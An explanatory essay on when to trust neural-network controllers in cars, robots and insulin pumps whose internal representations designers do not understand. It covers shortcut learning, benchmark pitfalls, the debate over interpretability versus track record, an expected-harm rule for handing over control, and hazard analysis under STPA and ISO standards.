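# Trusting autonomous control when designers do not know how a neural network represents the world

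## What designers do not know about a learned controller

A learned controller is a neural network whose outputs fully or partly steer a physical system, such as a car, robot arm, aircraft or medical pump. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers supply examples, usually recordings of people doing the job well, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs are close to the recorded ones. A network trained to drive may handle stop signs and cyclists even though nobody wrote rules for them, and the people who built it often cannot explain how it does so.

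A learned controller upsets the usual order of safety engineering, in which engineers write down what the software must do and then test that it does it. Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who works with the car industry, said around 2016 in IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe* that with machine learning, "you don't know how to write the requirements".

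### Modular and end-to-end driving

In a modular driving system, engineers divide driving into perception, prediction, planning and control. The perception module lists nearby objects, such as cars and pedestrians, with the position and speed of each. Engineers choose the classes of object in advance, and the software follows each object over time as a "track". The prediction module extends the tracks a few seconds ahead, and the planner picks a path around them. If the car hits a cyclist, an investigator can check the log to see whether the list contained a cyclist.

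The readable list passed between modules has drawbacks. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe how perception teams chase detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and how the hand-over between modules discards information from the original sensor data. The alternative is an end-to-end model, a single network trained to go from sensor data to a planned path or action without hand-defined stages between. Designers then lose the readable list and the chance to test each module by itself. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) add in *Driving the Wrong Way* that debugging becomes repeated rounds of collecting data and retraining, guided mainly by guesswork.

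In practice the distinction is less clear, because many systems called "end-to-end" still produce a bird's-eye map of the road or a grid of occupied space along the way. Guan and colleagues count them as end-to-end because training shapes these intermediate outputs to serve the final plan. Such a map is useful to an investigator, but some networks produce one only during training, as an extra task, so the deployed car has none. Even when the deployed car does produce a map, the planned path may not depend on it.

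### One scene, from pixels to a path

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately simple end-to-end model, which makes it a good example. Suppose a car is approaching a junction, the light is green and the route goes straight on.

The software resizes and crops the front camera's picture to 512 by 512 pixels. An image network turns the picture into a grid of 32 by 32 patches, with 384 numbers for each patch. The software also combines the car's motion over the last four seconds with the route instruction, 99 numbers in all, and converts them into another 384 numbers, called the planner query. Four layers then mix information from the picture into the query. From the final query, the network generates 50 candidate sequences of acceleration and turning rate, and ordinary equations of motion convert each sequence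 into a five-second path of 20 points.

A last small network then estimates each candidate's error, meaning its average distance from the path a human driver took:

error = (1/20) × Σ ‖planned position at step t − human's position at step t‖

The candidate with the lowest estimate becomes the plan.

Anyone with access to the model can read every number in this chain, but reading the numbers does not reveal what they mean. Together they form the learned representation, the pattern of internal activity by which a trained network encodes its inputs and what it infers from them. Nobody assigned one of the 384 numbers to mean "the light is green". Yet when Gagvani and colleagues edited the picture to turn the light red, leaving the past motion and the route unchanged, the chosen path changed from driving on to a full stop. Something in the query must therefore differ between the two pictures,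 but the edit alone does not show whether that difference reflects the state of the light or merely a red glow high in the image.

Designers hope that the network has formed a world model, a part of its representation that encodes the state of its surroundings and how they will change. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term lacks a precise definition. In *World Models* (2018), it meant a large predictive network that researchers build deliberately and pair with a small controller. Nobody built such a part in the junction example, so the question is whether training produced one.

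Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a criterion that researchers can test. Write α for the camera, which turns the world w into an input, and f₁ for the network's processing up to some chosen layer. Write φ for a simplified description of the world that a person cares about, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. The network contains that world model if some simple function g, often just a weighted sum, recovers the description from the activity at that layer:

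φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

The criterion also requires that no equally simple function can recover the state of the world directly from the raw input, since otherwise the network has learned nothing. Good behaviour is not enough to show that a network models the world. A lookup table can predict every board in tic-tac-toe, but it would be odd to say that the table has a model of the game. For the junction, φ might return the colour of the light and the distance to the stop line. The criterion covers only the present state of the world, and a driver also needs to know the effects of actions.

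### What is encoded, what is used, what happens elsewhere

Designers may not know what the network encodes, whether its output depends on what it encodes, or how it will behave when conditions change. They can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Motzkus and Bernhard analysed the internal activity of published driving models and found several features (directions in that activity that each appear to represent one thing) that respond to a car ahead. The features differ in their sensitivity to that car's distance, type and colour, although nobody designed the models to encode colour. An engineer can check for a fact she has in mind with a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from the activity, but this won't reveal anything she did not think to check for.

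An encoded fact may also have no effect on the steering. In simulated tests in *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a model called TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle on a blocked road but still output a full-speed plan and hit the vehicle. Motzkus and Bernhard found that removing the rear camera's image left one model's internal features unchanged, so the camera seems to do nothing, though a buyer reading the specification would probably have counted it as a safety feature.

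Even a designer who knows exactly what information a controller receives may not foresee how it will perform under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use. PlanT 2.0, another model in *Fail2Drive*, receives the true position of every object from the simulator, so errors in perception cannot explain its failures. Its score, which combines route progress, penalties for infractions and the share of clean runs, still fell by 69.5% on roads completely blocked by trucks, vans or hay bales.

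### Shortcuts and underspecification

Many of these failures seem to come from shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data without being its cause. In an example from the IEEE Spectrum article, engineers teach a car to avoid pedestrians by having people in orange safety shirts stand around. The network may learn to recognize orange shirts instead of arms and legs.

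Gerstenecker and colleagues measured a very similar effect in CARLA, the simulator that much of this research relies on. Construction sites in CARLA have a large warning sign and traffic cones. When they removed the cones but left the sign, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0, even though the obstruction was still in the road. TransFuser++ dropped from an already poor 33.15 to 0 when they removed the sign, again with the road still obstructed.

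If every blocked lane in the training data has cones beside it, "go round whatever blocks the lane" and "change lane at cones" fit the data equally well, so the network could learn either rule. This problem is called underspecification, and it means that networks with equal test scores can behave differently outside the test conditions. On the familiar routes in *Fail2Drive*, the models SimLingo and TransFuser++ scored 80.9 and 80.8, a difference too small to guide a choice between them. On altered versions of those routes, they scored 62.2 and 67.5.

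That pair is an illustration rather than a strict case, because the two models also differ by design. SimLingo uses one camera, and TransFuser++ adds laser ranging (lidar). Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, kept the design fixed. They trained the same model three times from different random starting points and got an average driving score of 39 in towns absent from training, with a standard deviation of 9 between runs. This is not a strict case either, because they did not select runs with equal scores, but the score clearly depends partly on chance in training.

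Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, doubted that the usual remedy of more data is practical, because every new sensor and set of conditions needs its own examples. Her cases are now old, but her objection does not depend on them. Some developers have instead added language models in the hope of getting something closer to reasoning. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) finds it unclear whether the resulting gains come from causal reasoning or from a new shortcut through the language itself. SimLingo, which can describe the scene in words, gives some reason to suspect a shortcut. When pedestrians walked along its lane, it often described a car or cyclist that was not there, and it collided in 87% of cases.

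The performance of the four strongest models in *Fail2Drive* fell by only 7.2% on average when the right response was to slow down for something unusual ahead, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. It fell by 53.6% when the models needed to do something rare in their training, such as stopping and waiting.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the network's plan with a recording of what a human driver did, without carrying out the plan. A closed-loop test lets the system act, in a simulator or on a road, so that its mistakes change what happens next. A network that relies on shortcuts can pass both kinds of test.

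Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, showed that a network can score well on an open-loop test, which compares its planned path with the human driver's, without any perception. They trained a small network on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, giving it only the car's own motion and the driving command. Its paths were on average 0.35 metres from the human's. Two leading models of the time, which had the same motion data plus cameras, averaged 0.37 and 0.46 metres. When the researchers replaced the better model's camera images with blank ones, its object detection collapsed but its plans barely changed. The car is driving straight in 73.9% of the data, so continuing as before is usually right.

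Gagvani and colleagues knew of this result and designed their model to avoid it, letting past motion and route enter only through the query. They report that the image then accounts for about a third of the variation in the model's features, alone or in combination with the other inputs, and that route and past motion account for the rest. A third may be enough on an empty straight road, but the figure is an average, so we cannot tell from it how much the image contributes at a junction, where it matters.

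Path error is also a bad guide to which model drives better. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven models and found no significant correlation between path error and closed-loop driving score. The model with the smallest error had the second-worst driving score. Newer open-loop tests do better because they check the plan for danger instead of measuring its distance from a recording. The NAVSIM benchmark scores a plan as

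score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a margin of time before a collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. Across eight models this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving. Eight is a small number, and the order still changed in places: SafeDrive, with the best safety figures of all, dropped from third to fifth. Wang and colleagues blame closed-loop penalties for slow driving. That explanation is shaky, since by their own account the scoring protocol they used for this comparison reports slow driving separately.

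A model can even improve its closed-loop score by relying on a shortcut. The models that Jaeger and colleagues examined receive their route as map points in the middle of the lane, about 30 metres apart. With these points, a model completed 84% of its routes on average, compared with 56% for the same design when it got only commands such as "turn right". To find out why, the researchers forced the car out of its lane, and the planned path bent towards the nearest point. Close to a point, this looks like skilled recovery. When the next point lies round a corner, the car cuts the corner and enters the oncoming lane. In one such case, the planned path cut across the road even though the model's own map of it was quite accurate.

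Closed-loop benchmarks also tend to reuse their training scenarios at test time, so a high score may reflect memorization. To test for this, Gerstenecker and colleagues paired each of 100 familiar routes with a second version that had the same location and traffic but differed in one respect. Success rates across seven models fell by 22.8% on average on the changed routes. They do not claim that the drop would be the same on real roads, and they consider robustness in the simulator necessary but not sufficient.

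### Current uses

This ignorance matters more when the network has more authority. Gagvani and colleagues name Wayve, a British firm, among the companies putting end-to-end driving models on public streets. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Waymo's robotaxis carried passengers in 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat to correct whatever part of their software is learned. Outsiders can seldom tell how much of a company's driving software is learned. Guan and colleagues left purely proprietary systems out of their survey when there was too little technical detail to compare them.

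Robotics researchers run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The network controls the arm directly, but the machine usually stays in one place. In aviation, Saab let software from the German company Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter in trials in 2025, with a safety pilot aboard. Civil aviation has been much warier. A decade ago Matthieu Roy, a dependability engineer who had worked in avionics, told IEEE Spectrum that nobody would put such an algorithm into a plane, because nobody could then prove the system correct. Medicine mostly uses learned systems to read scans, and a doctor decides what to do with the result. Automated insulin pumps act on the patient directly, but those on the market in 2025 relied mainly on conventional control formulas.

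## Deciding what would justify handing over control

Whoever decides on a handover should define what counts as enough evidence before collecting any, because people who want a system to pass can usually interpret the results as a pass. Someone who required only a driving score of 80 on familiar routes would have passed both SimLingo and TransFuser++ before learning about the imaginary cyclists.

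### Three grounds for trust

People can trust a learned controller because it has performed well so far, because they understand how it works, or because something else prevents it from doing serious damage. Most arguments for handing over control combine these reasons, but each reason supports a different conclusion.

A record of reliable performance is evidence that the same system will fail about as often as before in similar conditions, even if nobody has a theory of how the network works. However, the record covers only the conditions and the software version that produced it. A million miles driven in a desert city provide little evidence about driving in snow, and a retrained network is in effect a new controller. Collecting useful evidence about rare disasters also takes a long time.

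Knowing how a network works can help engineers predict its behavior in situations its record does not cover. If they know that a car slows down because it detects an obstruction, and would do so without the traffic cones, they have some reason to expect it to slow for obstructions they never tested. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes researchers who noticed that their network was picking up the word "portable" in x-ray images, which identifies the type of x-ray machine and is not direct evidence about the patient's lungs. Its accuracy on similar images would not have exposed this. But knowing how a network works does not show how often it will fail, and the knowledge is usually partial. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires understanding how a network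 works as a whole, which explaining it piece by piece does not provide.

Limits that hold whatever the network does can be trusted without a track record or an understanding of how the network works. An insulin pump, for example, can cap the hourly dose regardless of the network's output. But such limits protect only against dangers that somebody anticipated, and a cap on the dose doesn't protect a patient who gets too little insulin. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, quotes an old warning that mathematical proofs of software are only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate hazards. Many limits also depend on perception, since a rule against driving into objects works only if something detects them.

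### The dispute over understanding and reliability

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a good track record can make up for not understanding how a system works. Their arguments are mostly about medicine and criminal justice, where software advises a person who then decides, so they need some adapting to apply to machines that act by themselves.

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, meaning models whose form is constrained so that people can follow them. She calls it a myth that black boxes must be more accurate, which is the usual argument for using them. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it,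 which improved performance much more. She also cites COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict who will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county.

She is equally critical of explaining a black box with a second, simpler model. If the simple model matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the user doesn't know which ones. Maps of which parts of an image influence a network's output have a similar problem. In her example, the maps for one photograph of a dog look essentially the same whether the proposed label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

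Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age and number of arrests. A single pixel means almost nothing, and for images she claims only that designers can build in "some forms of interpretability" without losing accuracy. She floats a law that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A carmaker could comply by showing that no interpretable model drives as well as its network. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes a little further and doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. Driving from camera images looks like the hardest case for that claim. Rudin's weaker proposal, that sellers of black boxes must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, seems worth adopting for vehicles anyway, because it would force companies to try interpretable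 methods.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, took nearly the opposite position in 2019. *“Just” accuracy?* summarizes him as arguing that doctors often cannot explain how a treatment works, that their patients are no worse off for it, and that empirically supported accuracy matters most. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing why it stabilizes mood. Trusting a theory too much can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing more tissue would keep the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong.

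*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) describes the reasoning behind such views as a consistency argument, which holds that medicine should judge machine learning by the same evidential standards as its other interventions. The comparison with drugs slightly overstates how well a network's results carry over to new settings. A drug that works in one hospital acts on much the same human body in the next, whereas a network's accuracy can drop substantially, as Rudin notes, when a hospital buys new x-ray equipment. The drug standard is also demanding if applied strictly. Regulators approve a drug for a particular condition at a particular dose, and the equivalent for a car would be approval for particular roads, speeds and weather.

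In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) responds to London that even if a black box is reliable, doctors who cannot explain their decisions give less respectful and less effective care. He would allow black boxes only for patients in dire straits, or as a "co-pilot" whose answers the doctor can confirm independently, as with a spellchecker. The second exception does not cover driverless cars, because nobody can independently confirm a steering command in the half-second before it takes effect. His main objection is also weaker for driving. *“Just” accuracy?* argues for explanations so that scarce medical resources are allocated fairly, and Zerilli (2022) mentions people who want to challenge or appeal a decision about them. A cyclist at a junction has no decision to appeal and mainly needs the car to stop. Explanations do matter after a crash, when investigators and courts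 have to work out what went wrong.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) give a precise account of when someone can trust a process without inspecting it. They write about computer simulations, which run through too many steps for anyone to check. They call a process "epistemically opaque" to a person if she cannot access and survey every step of the justification for its result, and *essentially* opaque if human limits make this impossible. They argue that she can still be justified in believing the result if the process is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs and few false ones. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso makes another good one likely if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine produced it by luck.

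One cup of coffee doesn't show whether the machine that made it is reliable. So Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They consider verification and validation stronger evidence than expert knowledge, which they find rather weak by itself. They think much of their account extends to other uses of computers if the right methods exist.

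Some of those methods are unavailable for learned controllers. Verification checks that a program correctly solves its intended mathematical model, and a driving network has no such model. This is Koopman's complaint about requirements again. Validation, which compares results with the real world, still works. Robustness analysis checks whether substantially different models agree. In Durán and Formanek's example, researchers compared two epidemic simulations of Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing populations in a grid of cells. Ten driving networks trained on the same recordings, however, might agree only because they learned the same shortcut. Durán and Formanek also require every source of reliability to be reliable itself, and they admit they cannot say where this chain ends. In driving, the chain soon reaches the simulator, whose reliability also needs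 evidence.

A more basic problem with requiring interpretability is that the word has no settled meaning. It could mean that a person can follow every calculation, can give a plausible reason afterwards, or knows which inputs matter. Zerilli uses it for a property of explanations rather than systems, and Rudin accepts that no all-purpose definition exists. One response is to stop treating interpretability as a goal and ask what people want it for. They may want to detect discrimination, correct errors or reassure the public, and there might be a more direct way to achieve each aim. For example, someone can test whether a car brakes for wheelchair users by putting a wheelchair in front of it.

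This response is correct but incomplete, because the direct test depends on somebody having thought of wheelchairs. Insight is most valuable when the testers don't know what to test. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, which calls the two camps the "Validation View" and the "Explanation View", expects the need for explanation to be high while a tool is being developed and first introduced. A new controller has a short record, so the case for handing over control has to rest more on insight and limits. As the controller's record grows, the case can rest more on the record, until the controller is retrained or moved to a new city.

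### The comparison with human minds

Demanding explanations from machines can seem unfair when people are opaque too. MIRI points out that we can observe the human brain's inputs and outputs without knowing much about what happens in between. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, adds that even science done entirely by humans leaves some uncertainty, because induction can always go wrong. Driving examiners do not inspect learners' neurons. Drivers can say why they braked, but people often make up such reasons afterwards, and several reasons may fit the same action.

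The best reply is that people already know a lot about other people. Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*, an essay reprinted from The Conversation, argues that trust depends on predictability, and that humans can predict one another because they share the same human experience. The essay overstates its case in calling AI systems fundamentally unpredictable, since the failures in *Fail2Drive* were quite regular once someone had found the cue that caused them. But it is right about shared experience. A driving test lasts less than an hour and covers a tiny sample of situations, yet it works tolerably well because the examiner can assume that a learner who steers round an obstruction with cones will also steer round it without them. Nobody can assume this of a network, because PlanT 2.0 failed without the cones.

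Human drivers also share a biology, so studies of reaction times, night vision and the effects of alcohol and tiredness help predict how a new applicant will drive. Legislators have written corresponding rules on eyesight, drinking and working hours, and insurers have decades of claims by age and experience. A new network has no comparable record, so its makers have to supply the evidence themselves.

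So it makes sense to demand more evidence of safety from a machine than from a person, but to hold both to the same limit on harm. Being hit by a machine is no worse than being hit by a person, and it would be odd to let either injure more people than the other. The extra evidence is also easier to gather than it sounds, because engineers can test a network on the same near-miss a thousand times with one detail changed, which no examiner can do with a learner.

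### One network in every car

Human drivers make different mistakes on different days, whereas a thousand cars running the same network share all of its blind spots.

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of a serious failure, so the fleet averages one failure every ten days. If the failures are independent, they usually happen one at a time, roughly ten days apart. If they instead share a trigger, such as a bad map update that affects every car at once, the average stays the same, but all 1,000 cars fail on the same day about once every 27 years.

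The shared fault also makes the safety record misleading. The second fleet has about a 69% chance of going ten years without a failure. Its operator would then have 3.65 million clean car-days, and an analyst who counted them as separate trials would conclude that the daily failure rate per car was below one in a million. The true rate is a hundred times higher. Adding cars to the same streets therefore provides less evidence than the extra mileage suggests, and driving in new conditions provides more. A thousand crashes in one day are probably also worse than a thousand spread over 27 years, because ambulances and hospitals can cope with only so many at once. Whoever approves a fleet should therefore consider its worst plausible day as well as its average day.

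Sharing a network also has advantages. According to newmobility.news' *Level 4 autonomous driving Maserati gets Belgian highway permit* (2026), Waymo voluntarily took its robotaxis off freeways because they struggled to detect roadworks. Presumably every car had this weakness, but the company could remove them all with one decision, whereas no authority could do the same with all the human drivers who are bad at roadworks.

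### A rule for the decision

Hand over control only if the upper bound on the expected harm, safeguards included, is lower than the expected harm of the best available alternative. For each hour of use, the expected harm is roughly

H = r × (1 − c) × s + f × k

where r is the rate of dangerous errors by the controller, c is the share of them that the safeguards catch, and s is the average harm when one gets through. The second part covers the safeguards' own side effects: f is how often the fallback (the simpler behaviour or safe stop to which the system retreats) takes over, and k is the average harm each time it does. For a cautious upper bound, use the highest plausible values of r, s, f and k and the lowest plausible value of c.

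Suppose, with invented numbers, that the alternative causes one serious injury per million hours. The new controller makes a dangerous error at most once in 10,000 hours, the safeguards catch at least 99.5% of these errors, and each one they miss seriously injures someone. That is at most 0.5 injuries per million hours, so the controller appears to pass. But suppose the car also makes an emergency stop every 100 hours, and one stop in 10,000 causes a serious injury because another driver hits the car from behind. These stops add 1 injury per million hours, so the controller fails because the total could be as high as 1.5.

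Each ground for trust affects the formula differently. A driving record narrows the range for r statistically, which takes a lot of driving when failures are rare. Limits raise c or lower s. Insight has no term of its own, but it can justify applying a measured rate to conditions where nobody measured it. With little evidence of any kind, the upper bound stays high and handing over control is not justified, even if everyone's best guess is that the machine is safer.

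If an autonomous car's passengers could instead ride with a sober driver in a modern car with automatic emergency braking, the right comparison is with that alternative. The average human driver is then too low a standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. If nobody has measured the alternative's harm properly, the comparison should use a low estimate, so that ignorance about human drivers doesn't count in the machine's favour.

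This rule will sometimes reject a controller that is actually safer, and people will die as a result. I don't think we can avoid this without knowing the true rates in advance.

Waiting does less harm if limited trials can provide evidence in the meantime. The rule is also less strict for people whose alternative is bad, much as Chan makes an exception for patients in desperate situations. Whether to use a 95% or a 99.9% upper bound is a value judgement that the formula does not settle.

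### What changes the evidence needed

The severity of possible errors most obviously affects how much testing is needed. An error that does a hundred times more harm has to be a hundred times rarer, and ruling out rarer errors takes correspondingly more testing. A few weeks of ordinary work can show that a warehouse robot drops boxes rarely enough to be trusted.

If people can undo the harm an autonomous system causes, for example by replacing a damaged box, limited real use is a reasonable way to collect evidence about whether to hand over control. Otherwise, most of the evidence has to come beforehand, from simulation, closed tracks and supervised trials.

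A single total can hide a transfer of risk between groups. A robotaxi that halved injuries to passengers but slightly increased injuries to pedestrians might pass the rule overall, even though the pedestrians never agreed to the added risk and got nothing in return. The rule should therefore apply to each exposed group separately. Passengers and patients may choose to accept more uncertainty for their own benefit, but they can't accept it on behalf of others, such as cyclists.

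With a good fallback, designers need less evidence about the network and more about the fallback. They need much less evidence about the network in a delivery robot that can halt safely at any moment than about one in an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air. But the fallback has to work when the controller fails. If both rely on the same camera, a 99.5% catch rate in ordinary testing is very little evidence that the fallback will work when low sun blinds that camera.

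### A robotaxi and an insulin pump

An automated insulin pump reads a patient's blood sugar from a sensor every few minutes and adjusts the flow of insulin. Suppose a manufacturer wants a neural network to set the dose, and another company wants one to drive a taxi without a human driver.

| | Robotaxi | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Best alternative | Sober driver, modern car with automatic emergency braking | Pump that runs on conventional control formulas |
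| Worst harm | Deaths of passengers or bystanders, within seconds | Death of the patient from low blood sugar, usually over hours |
| Chance to reverse it | None after the collision | Sugar or glucagon, if someone notices in time |
| Who bears the risk | Passengers and everyone else on the road | Almost only the patient, who chose the pump |
| Fallback | Pulling over or stopping, which can cause a crash | Preset insulin rate, an alarm, injections by hand |

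Dose limits can provide much of the safety an insulin pump needs. Its most urgent danger is giving too much insulin, and engineers can cap the amount. The cap has to account for recent doses, because injected insulin keeps working for hours, and it has to allow the large dose a big meal requires. It doesn't prevent the pump from giving too little insulin, but that takes longer to become dangerous, which leaves more time for an alarm. The hardest case is probably a patient who sleeps through the alarm.

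Even so, the pump may be the harder of the two to justify. The conventional pump already works well, so a learned controller can remove only a small amount of harm, and the upper bound on the harm it might cause has to be lower than that amount. If the manufacturer can't show this, patients lose little by staying with the conventional formula.

No single numerical limit would protect people from a robotaxi, because braking hard is right when a child runs into the road but wrong when a lorry is close behind. The case for trusting the taxi therefore depends more on its record, and on understanding the system well enough to extend that record to scenes it has rarely met. Its operator can also narrow the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work, to places where the evidence is good, as Waymo did when it withdrew from freeways. The standard is stricter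 because it has to protect bystanders too, even if passengers would happily take the risk.

### Doing without a learned controller

The best available alternative may be a conventionally programmed machine. In July 2026 the Belgian company Aidoptation (2026) announced a permit to test a self-driving Maserati at up to 120 km/h on 100 km of the E313 and E314 motorways. The company says that its software, EdgeDrive, uses deterministic models built from first principles, with "no AI involved in decision-making", so that regulators and insurers can trace and audit what the car does.

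The Next Web's *This EU-first robocar tests at 120 km/h* says that a regulator is easier to persuade if the system can be read line by line. That is plausible, but calling the system "deterministic" adds little to the argument, because a trained network with fixed weights can also give the same output every time for the same input. The argument depends on whether a person can follow the program, and MIRI questions whether a system of 100,000 logical rules is still transparent in the way that one with 200 might be.

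The claim also covers only decisions. The car carries lidar, radar and cameras, and Aidoptation does not specify in its announcement whether a neural network interprets their data. If one does, the car could still hit a stalled lorry that the network missed, even if its planner is fully readable, and the audit trail would show a sound decision based on wrong information about the road.

The permit is weaker evidence than the headlines suggest, because it allows only phased tests with a safety driver who can take control at any time. newmobility.news reports that it took a year to obtain and that the authorities concentrated on safety and data protection. According to the Flemish government's *Roadmap for the commercial roll-out of autonomous transport*, Belgian law does not yet permit commercial use of such vehicles. Ethias, which insures the project, also backs the company, so its decision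 to insure the tests is not fully independent. Belga's *Belgium approves Tesla self-driving technology for public roads* reports that Belgium has authorized Tesla's supervised system for ordinary customers, with the driver legally responsible. That approval also requires a human ready to step in.

EdgeDrive has to satisfy the same rule as a network. Readable code makes mistakes easier to find and fix, but its programmers can still fail to foresee a situation. If that happens at 120 km/h, the car covers about 50 metres in the 1.5 seconds an average driver takes to react. The tests are meant to show whether hand-written decisions can cope with real motorway traffic. Aidoptation also plans to sell EdgeDrive as a safety module for other companies' automated vehicles. A carmaker could then keep its learned controller and use the readable program for emergencies.

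## Listing what the system must represent to be safe

A car can avoid only the hazards it detects in time, whether engineers write its decisions by hand or train a network to make them. A limit on expected harm does not specify what an engineer should look for inside a network, so she also needs a list of the facts the network must encode and how accurately and how early it must encode each one.

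### From operating conditions to hazards

The list starts with the operational design domain, which is the set of speeds, roads, places and environmental conditions a vehicle is designed for. A car that never leaves dry city streets doesn't need to recognize black ice. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, traces the term to a 2016 federal policy under which developers should state this domain. Uber's test cars in Tempe, Arizona, for example, drove only on mapped routes, at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), by day or night, but not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. The software would not engage off those routes, but the operator had to judge the weather.

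Descriptions like this cover roads and weather better than they cover people. On one stretch of Uber's route, the nearest crosswalks were 116 metres away in one direction and 820 metres in the other. A decorative brick path across the central reservation looked like a footpath, although signs beside it told pedestrians not to cross. Anyone who had stood there and asked what people were likely to do would have listed crossing the road, even though ten years of crash records for the stretch contained no injured pedestrians.

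The next step is to work out how the controller could cause harm in these conditions. A common method is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draw the control loop, in which the network commands the brakes, the brakes slow the car, and the sensors report back. For each command, they ask how it could create a hazard. The network might fail to brake, brake when it should not, brake too early or too late, or release the brakes too soon.

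Finally, the analysts ask how each unsafe control action could come about. Often the controller's picture of the situation, which STPA calls its process model, is wrong. A car that releases the brakes too soon may have registered a clear road while somebody was lying under the bumper. The analysis therefore identifies the facts the network must encode. With conventional software, an engineer can compare the process model with the code. Nobody wrote a process model for a learned controller, so STPA can establish only what the network ought to encode.

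Carmakers have long used the standard ISO 26262 for electronics that malfunction, but it assumes that the function would be safe if everything worked as intended. ISO 21448, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), covers road-vehicle hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO calls the underlying weakness a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the specification is incomplete or the performance is inadequate. A "triggering condition" is a circumstance that exposes this weakness, such as low sun shining into a camera. *Automotive Industry Insights*, from the vehicle-testing standards association ASAM, describes how analysts look for these conditions by going through use cases within the operational design domain.

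Triggering conditions can also combine. In one of ISO's examples, a car with motorway assistance has a camera to check that the driver is paying attention. Harm occurs only if the driver is inattentive, one condition makes the car steer wrongly, and another stops the camera from detecting the inattention. An analyst who considered each condition separately might dismiss both. ISO has listed the 2022 edition for revision since October 2025, so developers should check which edition applies to them.

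ISO 21448 already covers machine learning, but ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, goes into more detail. It describes how to turn a safety requirement on the whole car into requirements on a trained component by defining the range of inputs more closely, restricting the ways the output may be inadequate, and choosing metrics and thresholds. It also treats the training data as needing its own safety analysis, requirements and maintenance. If a car has to handle people pushing bicycles at night, for example, somebody must check that the data contains them. These requirements concern a network's inputs, outputs and data. For an end-to-end model, whose only output may be a path, it is also worth stating what the network must encode in computing that path.

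### How early and how accurately

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and a pedestrian is about to cross. The car starts braking 0.3 seconds after the network encodes the danger, then slows at 6 m/s².

stopping distance = 15 × 0.3 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 4.5 + 18.75 ≈ 23 m

stopping time = 0.3 + 15 / 6 = 2.8 s

The network must encode the crossing by the time the car is 23 metres away, and it must predict at least 2.8 seconds ahead, because the car takes that long to stop. Accident reports usually count the time to the actual impact, which is shorter. At a steady 15 m/s, the car would cover the 23 metres in 1.55 seconds. When the car is 23 metres away, a pedestrian walking into its path at 1.4 m/s would be about 2.2 metres from the point of impact and could still be on the pavement. "There is a pedestrian in the road" is therefore the wrong fact to list, because it becomes true too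 late. The network must encode that the pedestrian is going to step out, or the car must slow down wherever people stand near the kerb.

The required accuracy follows from the same numbers. If the planner leaves a margin of one metre on each side of the car, an error of more than a metre in her predicted position could mean she is in the car's path. An error of 0.36 m/s in her speed produces a one-metre error in position over 2.8 seconds.

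The limit on harm determines how often the network may miss such a pedestrian. If the car is allowed one dangerous error per 10,000 hours and meets such a pedestrian every ten hours, the network may miss at most one in 1,000, or fewer if the car makes other dangerous errors.

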